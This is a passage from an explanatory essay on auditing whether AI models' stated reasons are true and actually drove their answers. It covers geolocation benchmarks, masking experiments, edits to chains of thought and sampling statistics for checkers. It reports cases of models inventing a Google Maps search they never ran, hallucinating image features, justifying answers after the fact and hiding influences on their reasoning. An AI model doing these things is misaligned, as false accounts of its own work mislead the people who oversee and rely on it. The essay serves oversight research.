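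| Source of the chains | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with one another | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.2 11B (2024) | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4% |
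| A model told the location but shown no image | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | Given |
| An expert's chain for a different place | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | Not applicable |

All of these models are at least a year old. GPT-4.1 scored highest, 13 points below the experts, although it was worse than several other models at naming the country. The experts' average is far below 100 partly because two people can give different good reasons for the same answer, whereas a paraphrase of an expert's chain scored 97.9.

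Llama-3.2 was given the photographs, but its F1 score was only about six points higher than that of the model without them. Its precision was lower (22.3 against 27.9), as was that of the three other small open-weight models. Taken at face value, a match between Llama's claim and an expert's would be slight evidence that Llama had *not* been given the photographs (22.3/27.9, or 0.8). Llama's precision was probably lower because the model without images had the right location, whereas Llama often had the wrong one and filled its chains with remarks that no expert would bother to make.

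In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a higher F1 of 60.3 for a later system, GeoSkill, which gives a model tips distilled from champion players' reasoning. This score probably isn't comparable with the figures above, because they also report 48.9 for GeoCLIP, which matches images to locations and gives no reasons. Without the tips, GeoSkill scored 56.9. Some of the gain could come from learning which clues experts like to mention, even if the system examined the pictures no more closely.

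### Errors that a check catches and errors that it misses

*GeoRC* sorts the errors in low-scoring chains into four types. Checking against the photo works best on hallucinations, which describe things the photo doesn't show. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant factory as a particular sugar plant in Egypt, but the photo came from India.

A model makes a false action claim when it says it used a tool that it didn't use. For a scene in Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location. None of the models had tools, so anyone who knew the set-up could reject the claim without looking at the picture.

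A model makes a geographic misattribution when it ties a widespread feature to one country. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post in Czechia as the standard German design and answered Germany. A checker who compared only the description of the post with the photograph could pass the claim and miss the error, which is about where such posts occur.

Even a true regularity claim is weak evidence that the model looked at the photograph. Posts with black caps are common in Austria whether or not the photograph contains one, and a model can recall that fact without an image. The pass ratio is therefore close to 1. *GeoRC*'s scores don't measure how often such claims are true, because graders ignored this part of each statement. Under their rules, white outer lines "typical of Africa" counted as a match for white outer lines "typical of the Middle East".

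The fourth type, axiomatic irrelevance, covers remarks that are nearly always true and rule out almost no locations. For example, Llama-3.2's output described a blue sky with white clouds and a road that appeared well maintained. A rationale made up of such remarks could pass every check and still provide almost no evidence that the model had processed the photograph.

The models also missed small details the experts used, such as yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama, or distant snow poles in Norway. Most features the models cited took up much more of the image. This matters to a checker because a small, incidental detail is much harder to guess from a country's name than a general description of vegetation.

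### Four passes and one failure

The precision scores can serve as stand-ins for pass rates in a worked example. GPT-5 scored 49.7 and the model without images 27.9. If these were the percentages of claims that passed, then:

1. One pass would have a ratio of 49.7/27.9, or about 1.8.
2. One failure would have a ratio of 50.3/72.1, or about 0.7.
3. Four passes and one failure would together have a ratio of 1.78⁴ × 0.70, or about 7.

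A checker who began by thinking it 50% likely that the model had looked would end at 88%, or odds of 7 to 1, while one who began at 20% would end at about 64%.

However, the scores measure agreement with experts, not truth. A true detail that the expert left out earns little or no credit, so the real pass rates could be much higher, and that could greatly change what the same five results imply. Suppose 95% of claims by a model that looked were true, compared with 60% of invented claims. A pass would then have a ratio of about 1.6, and a failure a ratio of 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. Four passes and one failure would multiply to about 0.8, which slightly favours invention. The failure outweighs the passes because a model that looked would rarely make a false claim.

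Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the claims pass or fail independently under each hypothesis, but claims about the same object usually don't. If a model has guessed the right kind of post, its statements about the post's colour, cap and reflector will tend to be right together. In the extreme case, the first pass would make the other three certain under both hypotheses, so those three would add nothing and the total would be 1.78 × 0.70, or about 1.2, instead of 7.

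The result also depends on which kind of invention the checker suspects. The model without images had the true city and country, much as a chatbot would if its input included a caption. An expert's chain for an unrelated place has a precision of 2.8, and a pass by GPT-5 would have a ratio of about 18 against that alternative. Checks are therefore much better at exposing reasons invented for the wrong place than reasons invented by a model that has the right one.

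### Looking at the picture after deciding

All of these ratios compare a model that looked at the photograph with one that made things up. Neither hypothesis covers a model that chose its answer for some other reason, then found features in the photograph to support it. Its rationale would be unfaithful, but its claims would come from the photograph, just as a faithful model's would. When a check passes, the ratio between the faithful model and this unfaithful one may be close to 1.

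The invented figures below show what this does to an audit. The checker starts with three possibilities and confirms three independent claims.

| Possibility | Before the checks | Chance that each claim passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 40% | 90% | 49.5% |
| Looked, but wrote the reasons after deciding | 40% | 90% | 49.5% |
| Made up without looking | 20% | 30% | 0.9% |

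The passed checks nearly rule out that the model made up its reasons. But they raise the chance that the rationale is faithful by less than ten percentage points, and further passes could never raise it above 50%, because each pass supports the first two possibilities equally.

In practice, the ratio between those two could be above or below 1. A model that writes its reasons after deciding can choose the features that are easiest to see, while a faithful rationale has to include the clue that mattered even if the model misread it, so faithful rationales might fail more often. But a model that has already decided on Germany may describe German features that aren't there.

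*GeoRC* leans towards the second view. It reports that models' chains often jumped to a conclusion and then justified it, and it attributes many of the errors to this habit. But the prompt asked for the location first and the evidence second, which may explain the order. The study also didn't measure whether chains that began with the conclusion contained more errors than others. To estimate the ratio, an auditor would need rationales already known to be faithful or unfaithful, and experiments with hidden hints could supply some of the unfaithful ones.

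Grok's answer of "Venice" is better evidence that the shirt influenced it than the shirt's presence in the picture is, though it isn't conclusive. A model is unlikely to name Venice for a street in Valencia unless something suggested it, but Grok could have described the shirt no matter what led it to Venice.

### Good reasons and right answers

If a model's answers came from true and relevant reasons, better reasons should accompany better answers. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where on Earth?* with EarthWhere, a benchmark that includes 310 pictures to be located at street level. The pictures came from videos in which people worked out a location step by step. Volunteers verified 861 clues from them, and a judge model recorded which clues each tested model had used in its reasoning.

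Some clues narrow down a location more than others, so each clue was weighted by its Shapley value. This is the weighted average, over every combination of the other clues, of how much adding the clue improves the best achievable answer. The judge model estimated the quality of the answers. A model's thinking score is the sum of the weights of the clues it used.

Across models, the correlation between thinking scores and answer scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. At the highest correlation, thinking scores accounted for only about 15% of the variation in answer scores. Qian and colleagues found that models often identified several clues correctly but missed the decisive one. On one group of pictures, increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high raised its thinking score from 0.18 to 0.32, while its answer score fell from 81.9% to 75.6%.

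The researchers treat a higher correlation as a sign of more faithful reasoning, but this is doubtful. A legible street sign in a picture makes a model more likely both to mention the sign and to answer correctly, even if it writes its reasons after choosing its answer. A low correlation doesn't prove unfaithfulness either. GPT-5 had the lowest figures, but it showed only summaries of its reasoning, which could have left out clues it used.

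A smaller audit provides enough detail to calculate likelihood ratios for right answers. In *AffectOmni*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos. Software turned the model's reasoning into instructions for SAM3, a program that outlines objects in video. Annotators saw the question and the outlined regions, but not the reasoning or the right answer. They judged whether the regions were relevant to the question.

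The model answered 67 of 100 questions correctly. The annotators judged the regions relevant for 55 of those 67 and for 11 of the 33 wrong answers. The ratios follow directly:

- Relevant: (55/67) / (11/33), or about 2.5
- Irrelevant: (12/67) / (22/33), or about 0.27

Based on the model's overall record, an answer had a 67% chance of being right before anyone saw the regions. A judgement of "relevant" raised this to 83%, and a judgement of "irrelevant" lowered it to 35%, so a failed check changed the estimate about twice as much as a passed one.

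These ratios apply only to whether the answer was right, so they can't be used to judge whether the rationale was faithful. The check was also easier to pass than it sounds. For example, one question asked whether the man on the left was surprised, so a model could have known which person to mention from the question alone.

### Confirming the innocent parts of a tip

American courts have faced a similar problem with anonymous tips. Police can often confirm the harmless details in a tip before they can test the accusation, and judges have to decide how much confirming those details supports the accusation.

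In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the tip was a letter to police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, about a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates. The letter accused them of selling drugs and keeping more than $100,000 worth in their basement. It predicted that Sue would drive to Florida, where the car would be loaded with drugs, and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back. Investigators confirmed that Lance flew to Florida, spent the night in a motel room registered in Sue's name and headed north in the family car the next morning.

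None of this was illegal, but the Court held that it helped to justify a search warrant. The majority stressed that whoever wrote the letter had predicted actions that outsiders couldn't easily foresee. That person had probably learned the couple's travel plans from them or from someone they trusted, and could have learned about the drugs the same way. Justice Stevens, dissenting, replied that many innocent people fly to Florida, meet a spouse and drive home together. In likelihood-ratio terms, he was arguing that the confirmed details were fairly probable even if the accusation was false.

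The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller had told police that a young Black male in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched someone there who fitted the description and found a gun. The Court unanimously ruled the search unlawful. The caller's accurate description of the suspect didn't show any knowledge of a hidden crime. A tip had to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", not just in identifying a person. The gun didn't change the ruling, because the Court judged the officers by what they knew before the search.

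According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, dissenting judges in Florida would have allowed the search even if police could verify only the innocent details, citing the danger from armed people. That is an argument for acting on weaker evidence when the stakes are high, but it doesn't make the plaid shirt better evidence of a gun.

A model's description of a photograph is usually more like the plaid shirt than the travel plans. Anyone at the bus stop could see the shirt, and any model with the photograph can describe the street, whatever produced its answer. The reasoning in *Gates* works because someone close to the couple could know about both the travel plans and the drugs. A model can describe the street from the photograph without knowing how it reached its own decision. The nearest equivalent to the letter's predictions would be a correct forecast of how the model would answer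 with a clue removed.

### When one false detail is enough

The letter about the Gateses also wrongly predicted that Sue would fly home, when in fact she returned by car with Lance. Stevens thought this mistake undermined the tip, partly because the predicted journeys would always have left one of them at home, as if to guard something valuable. The majority answered that informants don't have to be infallible. How much the mistake should count depends on how often someone with real inside knowledge would make it. Travel plans change, so a well-informed writer could easily have got this detail wrong, and the failure ratio may not have been far below 1.

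Frederick Cook's claim to have been the first person to climb Denali, in Alaska, in 1906 is a clearer case. He offered a photograph, supposedly of the summit, as support. *GeoRC* recounts that geolocation later showed the photograph was taken on a different mountain, which helped to discredit his claim.

A climber who had reached the summit might misremember the temperature or the time of day, but he would be very unlikely to present another mountain as the summit, so this failure has a ratio close to zero. The photograph was also central to the account. A real photograph from a summit nobody else had reached would have been very strong evidence for Cook, since he could hardly have got it any other way. Even so, a climber could conceivably mix up his pictures, so the other evidence against Cook still mattered.

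Few claims in a rationale are as decisive as Cook's photograph, but Gemini's reported search on Google Maps is one of them. If the search was invented, that alone would show that the account is partly unfaithful. A misread reflector would be much weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. Neither failure would prove the answer wrong, and Gemini was right that the road it claimed to have found on Google Maps was in Ukraine.

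## Testing whether a verified claim moved the answer

Suppose a checker has confirmed two claims in the model's rationale, that a short white post with a black cap stands beside the Slovenian road and that posts like this are common in Austria and the former Yugoslavia. The model also wrote, "The post made me think of this region." If this influence claim is true, the model should name the region less often without the post. An auditor who can run the model again can test this.

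### Masking a road post

This is a hypothetical test with invented results. The auditor turns off the model's search tool, which might find the original picture and its caption, and strips the metadata from the file. Each request uses the same wording in a new session, so the model can't see its earlier answers.

The auditor prepares four versions of the photograph: the original, one with a grey patch over the post, one with a patch of the same size over a litter bin, and one with the post swapped for a German-style one. The rationale never mentioned the bin, so the bin version is a control that shows how much a patch alone changes the answer. The auditor writes down how the answer should change across the versions if the influence claim is true, then asks about each version 20 times.

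| Photograph | Austria or former Yugoslavia | Germany | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Bin masked (control) | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Post masked | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| German-style post substituted | 5 | 13 | 2 |

The repeats are necessary because a model picks its words partly at random. If it names the region 95% of the time, two runs on the *same* picture will disagree about one time in ten (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), so a difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs per version, a gap as large as 18 versus 11 would occur only about 3% of the time if the choice of which object to cover made no difference.

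Masking the post makes the model less likely to name the region, but it still does so in 11 of 20 runs, so something else in the picture must also suggest the region. Substituting a German-style post is more informative, because losing any detail might make a model less certain, but this post should push it towards Germany in particular, and 13 of the 20 answers go that way. The table groups the countries because the rationale uses the post as evidence for the region, so a move from Slovenia to Austria wouldn't count against the rationale.

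These results would show that the post tends to influence the model's answer to this picture, but the model might still have relied on the sign instead in the run that produced the rationale.

The test also covers only the reasons the auditor thinks to change. A model can leave an influence out of its account. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that 11.8% of the responses that followed a misleading hint mentioned the hint in neither the reasoning nor the answer. An auditor should therefore also mask a few things the rationale doesn't mention, starting with any caption or visible text.

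### Masking values in a patient's chart

*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* describes Cedar, a system that reads 18 months of a young patient's records and estimates the probability of an outcome, such as high blood pressure, at 24 months. Cedar lists the values it relied on and rates the importance of each. Its designers compared this cited evidence with the record, then removed it.

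The comparison with the record found 4 mismatches among 70,246 cited values, so more than 99.99% passed. A value passed if it differed from the recorded one by no more than 0.5 or 5%, whichever was larger. A cited HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.8% would therefore match a recorded 7.2%, although only the cited value meets the study's treatment target of below 7%.

The designers then took 110 predictions, containing 3,096 cited values, and ran Cedar's reasoning stage again with parts of the record masked. For patients with type 2 diabetes, the average changes were:

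| What Cedar could see | Average change in the predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Only the values it had cited | 0.05 |
| Everything except its top-ranked citation | 0.11 |
| Everything except its ten top-ranked citations | 0.32 |
| Everything except ten values chosen at random | 0.065 |

Masking the ten top-ranked citations moved the prediction about five times as far as masking ten random values. This is good evidence that the cited values together influenced Cedar. But on average, only 8% of a type 2 patient's cited values and 5% of a type 1 patient's moved the probability by 0.10 or more when masked individually.

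The designers also plotted the importance Cedar assigned to each value against the effect of masking it. The median effect was only about 0.01, so a high importance rating doesn't mean that the prediction depended on that value alone. The ranking still seems to carry some information, since masking the top-ranked citation moved the prediction by 0.11 on average. (A few large effects can raise an average without changing a median, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

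Random values are a fairly easy control to beat because they include many that no doctor would consult, while Cedar relied most on obvious ones such as body mass index and the recent course of the outcome itself. A doctor who had never seen Cedar's explanation might have listed ten values that moved the prediction just as far. Comparing Cedar's list with a doctor's would show whether Cedar's contains anything specific to its decision.

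Reasons that influence an answer can also lead to a wrong one. Two endocrinologists reviewed 31 of Cedar's wrong predictions without knowing the predictions were wrong. In 29 cases, at least one of them reached the same wrong prediction from Cedar's rationale.

### Testing the doubtful claims in an explanation

Cedar's designers masked whatever it had cited. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, describe a system called FAX that picks out the doubtful claims in an explanation and tests those. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) FAX uses a language model to explain the decisions of a different AI system, such as a program trained to play a game:

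1. The language model drafts an explanation with the help of standard analysis tools.
2. It splits the draft into claims and notes what supports each one. A claim is doubtful if it rests on an unreliable tool or on the language model's own background knowledge.
3. It plans up to three tests for each doubtful claim, preferably tests whose result the claim predicts.
4. It edits the state of the game, runs the player on the edited state, and marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
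5. It rewrites the explanation, keeping corroborated claims, removing or correcting refuted ones, and omitting or hedging the rest.

For example, a draft might include the claim that the player made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on 41 questions about three players of the survival game Crafter. One player sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. The language model that FAX runs on also served as the evaluator, turning each explanation into five predictions about what the player would do in edited game states. The researchers then ran the player to see which predictions were right.

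FAX's explanations produced correct predictions 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best rival method. Without the tests, the same system scored 17%, although its explanations were just as fluent and informative. Almost all of the gain therefore came from running the player to test the draft, since asking the language model to reflect on the draft instead raised the score only to 18%.

More than half of the predictions still failed. The benchmark may also favour FAX, since the benchmark and FAX both edit game states and see what the player does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give a rival method the same number of extra runs without aiming them at particular claims. They also caution that the 46% is not the share of true statements in an explanation.

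Their results on three standard datasets, including one about diabetes and one about reoffending, show auditors that an explainer can score well without access to the system it explains. On these datasets, the score measured whether an explanation predicted the direction in which a change would move the model's output, so guessing would score 0.50. A language model without access to the system scored 0.74, ahead of FAX's 0.70. It could probably guess how any sensible model would treat a familiar feature such as blood glucose. When the researchers retrained each system without its most important feature, FAX scored 0.71 and the language model scored 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures).

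The road post has the same weakness as a test case. Anyone who knows Austrian roads would expect a black-capped post to affect a good model's answer, so confirming that it does is only modest evidence that the rationale reflects this model's reasons. A better test would use a claim an outsider wouldn't have guessed, such as that the colour of the road markings mattered more than the post.

### Deleting a sentence of the reasoning

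When a model writes its reasoning before the answer, an auditor can edit the reasoning instead of the input. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models. They asked each model to think step by step. For each sentence of the reasoning, they removed only that sentence, gave the model the rest, and recorded whether the answer changed.

Basu and Chakraborty report that on 486 medical exam questions, removing any single reasoning step changed the answer of Claude Opus 4.6-R, an earlier Anthropic model, only 1.7% of the time. In one example, the model lists a patient's symptoms after a heart procedure, notes a raised count of a type of white blood cell, and diagnoses cholesterol embolization syndrome. They call this kind of reasoning decorative because deleting a step such as the one about the blood count almost never changes the answer.

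That conclusion goes too far. Their prompts kept the original question, so a model that lost the sentence about the blood count could still read the count there. It could usually also read the later steps, and in the example the last step names the diagnosis, so the model could copy it. The model may still have used the blood count, since the 1.7% shows only that the answer seldom depended on a particular sentence being present when everything else was still there.

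A high rate of changed answers can also mislead. On the same medical questions, deleting a step changed Nemotron-Ultra's answer 73% of the time, but it got only 26% of the questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer changed 65% of the time, and it got 42% right. Some of these answers may have changed because the model was unsure and would have switched after almost any edit. Deleting an irrelevant sentence would be a useful control, as masking the bin was.

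### Inserting a false argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, added text instead of deleting it. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including law, mathematics and programming, each paired with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They ran 12 open models on each problem twice, once normally and once with the flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. A model had to meet two conditions to count as faithful on a problem:

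- **Stance consistency:** In both runs, the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer support the same conclusion, unless the model identifies a specific reason for changing course.
- **Causal influence:** The inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

The study counted only the cases where the inserted argument contradicted the model's original reasoning, because otherwise a faithful model would not need to change its answer.

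Models failed in 49.7% of these cases. Pass rates ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and from 24% in programming to 70% in legal questions. In most failures, the model was inconsistent after the insertion. Typically, its reasoning followed the flawed argument, but its answer returned to the original conclusion without acknowledging the change. After the researchers controlled for differences between models and tasks, accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness.

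Under this definition of causal influence, a model would fail if its output identified the planted mistake but kept the original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer would have changed. Such an output plainly responds to the argument. The 49.7% therefore measures how these models handle a bad argument inserted into their reasoning, not how often their ordinary rationales are unfaithful.

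The two studies also seem to disagree about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting a step mattered most for models trained to reason this way. On arithmetic problems, deleting a step changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 9% of the time for GPT-5.4. Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful cases from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. Both findings could be right, because a model may need its written steps to solve a problem and still correct a planted error without mentioning it.

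Another objection to editing the written reasoning is that the model may not treat the edited text as its own. Han and colleagues had this problem with commercial models, some of which detect changes to their stored reasoning. When the researchers instead supplied the flawed argument in a separate message, the models often treated it as the user's. Basu and Chakraborty assume that a model treats shortened reasoning as genuine. They note that shuffling the sentences gave similar results, but this only partly supports the assumption, since a model could detect both kinds of edit.

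Even when a model accepts an edit to its reasoning, the edit tests something different from a change to the input. Deleting "a white post stands beside the road" leaves the post in the photograph, where the model can still detect it. If masking the post changes the answer but deleting the sentence doesn't, the answer depends on the post but doesn't require the sentence describing it.

An auditor can match the edit to the claim. "The post made me think of this region" is a claim about the photograph, so the auditor can test it by editing the photograph. Editing the model's written reasoning is better for testing whether a calculation in one line affected the next. If the model wrote its reasons after giving its answer, only the input is worth editing, because those reasons can't have affected the answer.

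### Reasons that back each other up

Removing one reason at a time can make every reason look idle. Suppose the photograph contains both the post and a legible Slovene sign. The table gives invented rates at which two models answer "Slovenia":

| Visible clues | Model A: either clue is enough | Model B: needs both clues |
|---|---|---|
| Post and sign | 90% | 90% |
| Post only | 90% | 20% |
| Sign only | 90% | 20% |
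| Neither | 20% | 20% |

In model A, masking both clues lowers the rate by 70 points but masking only one has no effect, so an auditor who tested the clues one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. In model B, masking either clue produces the full 70-point drop, so adding the two effects would give an impossible 140. Averaging over the combinations with Shapley values would credit each clue with 35 points in both models, hiding the difference in how the clues work together, which only the full table shows.

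The number of combinations doubles with each clue, so ten clues would need 1,024 versions of the photograph. Masking all the cited clues together, then smaller groups, requires fewer versions. If the answer stays the same when every cited clue is masked, something the rationale doesn't mention must be enough to produce it, although the cited clues may still have contributed to the original answer.

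A separate experiment in the diabetes study shows one kind of evidence substituting for another. The researchers split each record into the history of the outcome being predicted and everything else, which they called the clinical context. They scored predictions by how often the model ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. The history alone scored 0.79, and adding the context to a complete history changed the score by at most 0.018. But when the researchers had withheld so much of the history that the context alone did better, adding the context to the remaining history raised the score by 0.076 on average. This experiment measured accuracy, not influence, but it shows that evidence can seem to add little until other evidence is missing.

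Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain their lowest figures. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, removing a step can disrupt at most one of the k routes, so the share of steps that matter, n, can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4 had an n of 0.1% on film reviews. They take this to mean that it had at least 1,000 routes to deciding whether a review was positive, which would be absurd.

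The inequality is reversed. If n ≤ 1/k, then k ≤ 1/n, so an n of 0.1% means *at most* 1,000 routes. Two routes would be enough to keep the answer unchanged, because removing a step from one would leave the other intact.

One of their own experiments suggests that redundancy matters. They wrote short texts with different arrangements of clues. Deleting a step changed Claude's answer 3% of the time when a text contained a single clue, and 35% of the time when the clues conflicted, as in a review that praised the story and criticised the acting. With one clue, the steps probably all repeated it, whereas with conflicting clues, losing one could change the answer.

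### Edits that look unnatural

Real roads don't have grey rectangles beside them, so a model might react to the patch itself, or infer from its shape and position that it hides a post. The patch over the bin controls for the model's reaction to an unusual patch, but not for what the model can infer about the object behind it.

Masked records have similar problems. In a real chart, a missing test may itself be a clue, for example that the patient missed an appointment. The remaining values can also reveal the hidden one. The diabetes researchers point out that glucose readings may partly substitute for a withheld HbA1c, in which case masking the HbA1c would understate how much the model relied on it.

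This objection has only partial answers. Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, marks a claim as inconclusive when an edit is invalid, so a bad test doesn't count as a refutation. The method also suits a game, whose state is a set of separate features that a program can change one at a time. Objects in a photograph are harder to change separately because they overlap, cast shadows and share light.

For the road photograph, the auditor could hide the post in several ways, such as with a grey patch, a blur or painted-in grass. If every edit lowered the rate by a similar amount, the drop would be unlikely to come from a quirk of one edit. The auditor could also use a second photograph, taken a few metres along the same road with the post out of frame. That photograph would need no editing, but the hills, sign and road surface would also differ slightly.

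## How many claims to check, and which

The test with the masked road post took 80 runs of the model, so an auditor can test only a few influence claims that way. Checking a claim against a photograph or a weather record is quicker, but a long rationale may still contain more claims than anyone has time to check. How many to check depends on what the checker wants to learn. A journalist about to publish needs to know whether a particular rationale contains a false claim, while someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often its claims are false across many rationales.

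### Finding a false claim in one rationale

Suppose a rationale makes 20 claims, two of them false, and a checker picks five at random. The checker misses both false claims if both are among the 15 left unchecked. The first has a 15 in 20 chance of going unchecked, and the second then has a 14 in 19 chance, so the checker misses both 55% of the time and catches at least one 45% of the time. With ten checks, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (10/20 × 9/19), or 76%.

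In general, if D of N claims are false, n random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only true claims. For a rationale with 20 claims, the formula gives:

| Claims checked | One is false | Two are false | Four are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 72% |
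| 10 | 50% | 76% | 96% |
| 14 | 70% | 92% | 99.7% |

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure a sample of the containers to see whether any hold less than the records show. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA (2022), gives a formula for the sample size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing every defective container. The formula is approximate, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it never requires more than three items beyond the exact calculation in the cases that matter for safeguards. The agency's low, medium and high verification levels aim for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. For 20 claims with two false, these levels would require 3, 6 and 14 checks.

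The inspectors don't know D, the number of defective containers, so they use the smallest number that would matter. If they are worried about the loss of 8 kilograms and each container holds 2, a thief would have to empty at least four, so D is 4. A checker can likewise ask how many false claims it would take to change their mind about an answer. If a rationale lists a dozen weak clues that a road is in Slovenia, four might be enough.

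However, even one invented reverse image search would be serious. With D equal to 1, a 90% chance of catching it requires checking 18 of the 20 claims, so it would be much easier to check every action claim instead. Similarly, under *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, financial auditors should examine every item for which they aren't willing to accept the risk of sampling, such as one that could by itself make the accounts materially wrong, and sample only from the rest.

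The same standard has a sensible rule for items that auditors can't check, for example because a document is missing. They can leave the item unexamined if their conclusion would stay the same even if the item were wrong. Otherwise, they look for other evidence. Someone checking an AI's explanation could do the same when a road sign is too blurred to read.

All these figures assume that the checker will recognise a false claim when they examine it. An inspector has to both select a defective item and identify it as defective, and the IAEA separates the probabilities of these two steps.

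### Estimating an error rate over many rationales

Now suppose a checker takes one random claim from each of 60 rationales and all 60 are true. If a proportion p of the model's claims were false, the probability of 60 passes in a row would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest error rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
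3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n

If 60 checks find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were 5% or higher, 60 checks would find no errors at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%.

The PCAOB uses the same numbers. If an auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company's controls and finds no failures among 60 items, the auditor may accept the risk that the true rate is above 5%. With two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. Two failures in 60 is only 3.3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 10%.

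The number of checks needed rises quickly as the tolerable rate falls. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes almost 3,000. Only checking every claim can show that the rate is zero. Similarly, according to plant inspection guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), sampling can show that an infestation is below a stated level, but never that a pest is absent.

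A low error rate is also weak evidence that any one rationale is entirely true. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, a rationale with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being entirely true (0.95²⁰).

### Claims that fail together

Errors within a rationale are usually related, even when they concern different objects. If a model misreads a German sign as Slovene, its statements about the language, the country and the local road rules may all be wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that on most of its tasks, the probability that a model got a claim right depended on how many of its earlier claims were right. This held for both reasoning and ordinary models.

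Research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report, show a similar pattern. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced possible links between errors on 100 tasks they chose for being error-prone. For Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that seemed to lead to others occurred in the first third of the run. But agents rarely based a planned action on an earlier false claim (0.2% to 1.8% of actions, depending on the agent).

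This is a reason to check early claims when looking for an error, but not when estimating an error rate. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) notes that errors often become more frequent towards the end of an output, so a checker who always took the first five claims could underestimate the rate.

Correlated errors also reduce how much information each check adds. Let σ² be the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, and let ρ be the correlation between the results for two claims from the same rationale. ρ is 0 when the results are uncorrelated and 1 when the claims all pass or all fail together. The number of passes among m uncorrelated claims has variance mσ². With correlation, each claim also adds ρσ² for each of the other m − 1 claims, so the variance becomes mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The bracketed factor is the design effect, and dividing the number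 of checks by it gives the effective sample size.

If someone checks five claims in each of 60 rationales and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. The 300 checks are worth about 100 independent ones. Spreading the same 300 checks differently changes their value:

| Claims checked per rationale | Rationales | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
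| 2 | 150 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 5 | 60 | 3 | 100 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.5 | 29 |

To estimate an error rate, it is therefore often better to check fewer claims per rationale across more rationales. One claim per rationale isn't always best, because starting on a new photograph takes time. If starting on one takes four times as long as checking one more claim, then at this correlation it is most efficient to check two claims per rationale. A journalist with a single rationale should instead check as many of its claims as possible, because if two of 20 claims are false, checking one at random will find a false claim only 10% of the time.

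Clustering raises the upper limit on the error rate even when no check fails. For 300 independent passes, the rule of three gives a limit of 1%. Using the effective sample size of 100 instead gives 3%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide when every check passes, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary between clusters. For 60 rationales with five passes each and ρ at 0.5, that model gives a limit of about 2.2%.

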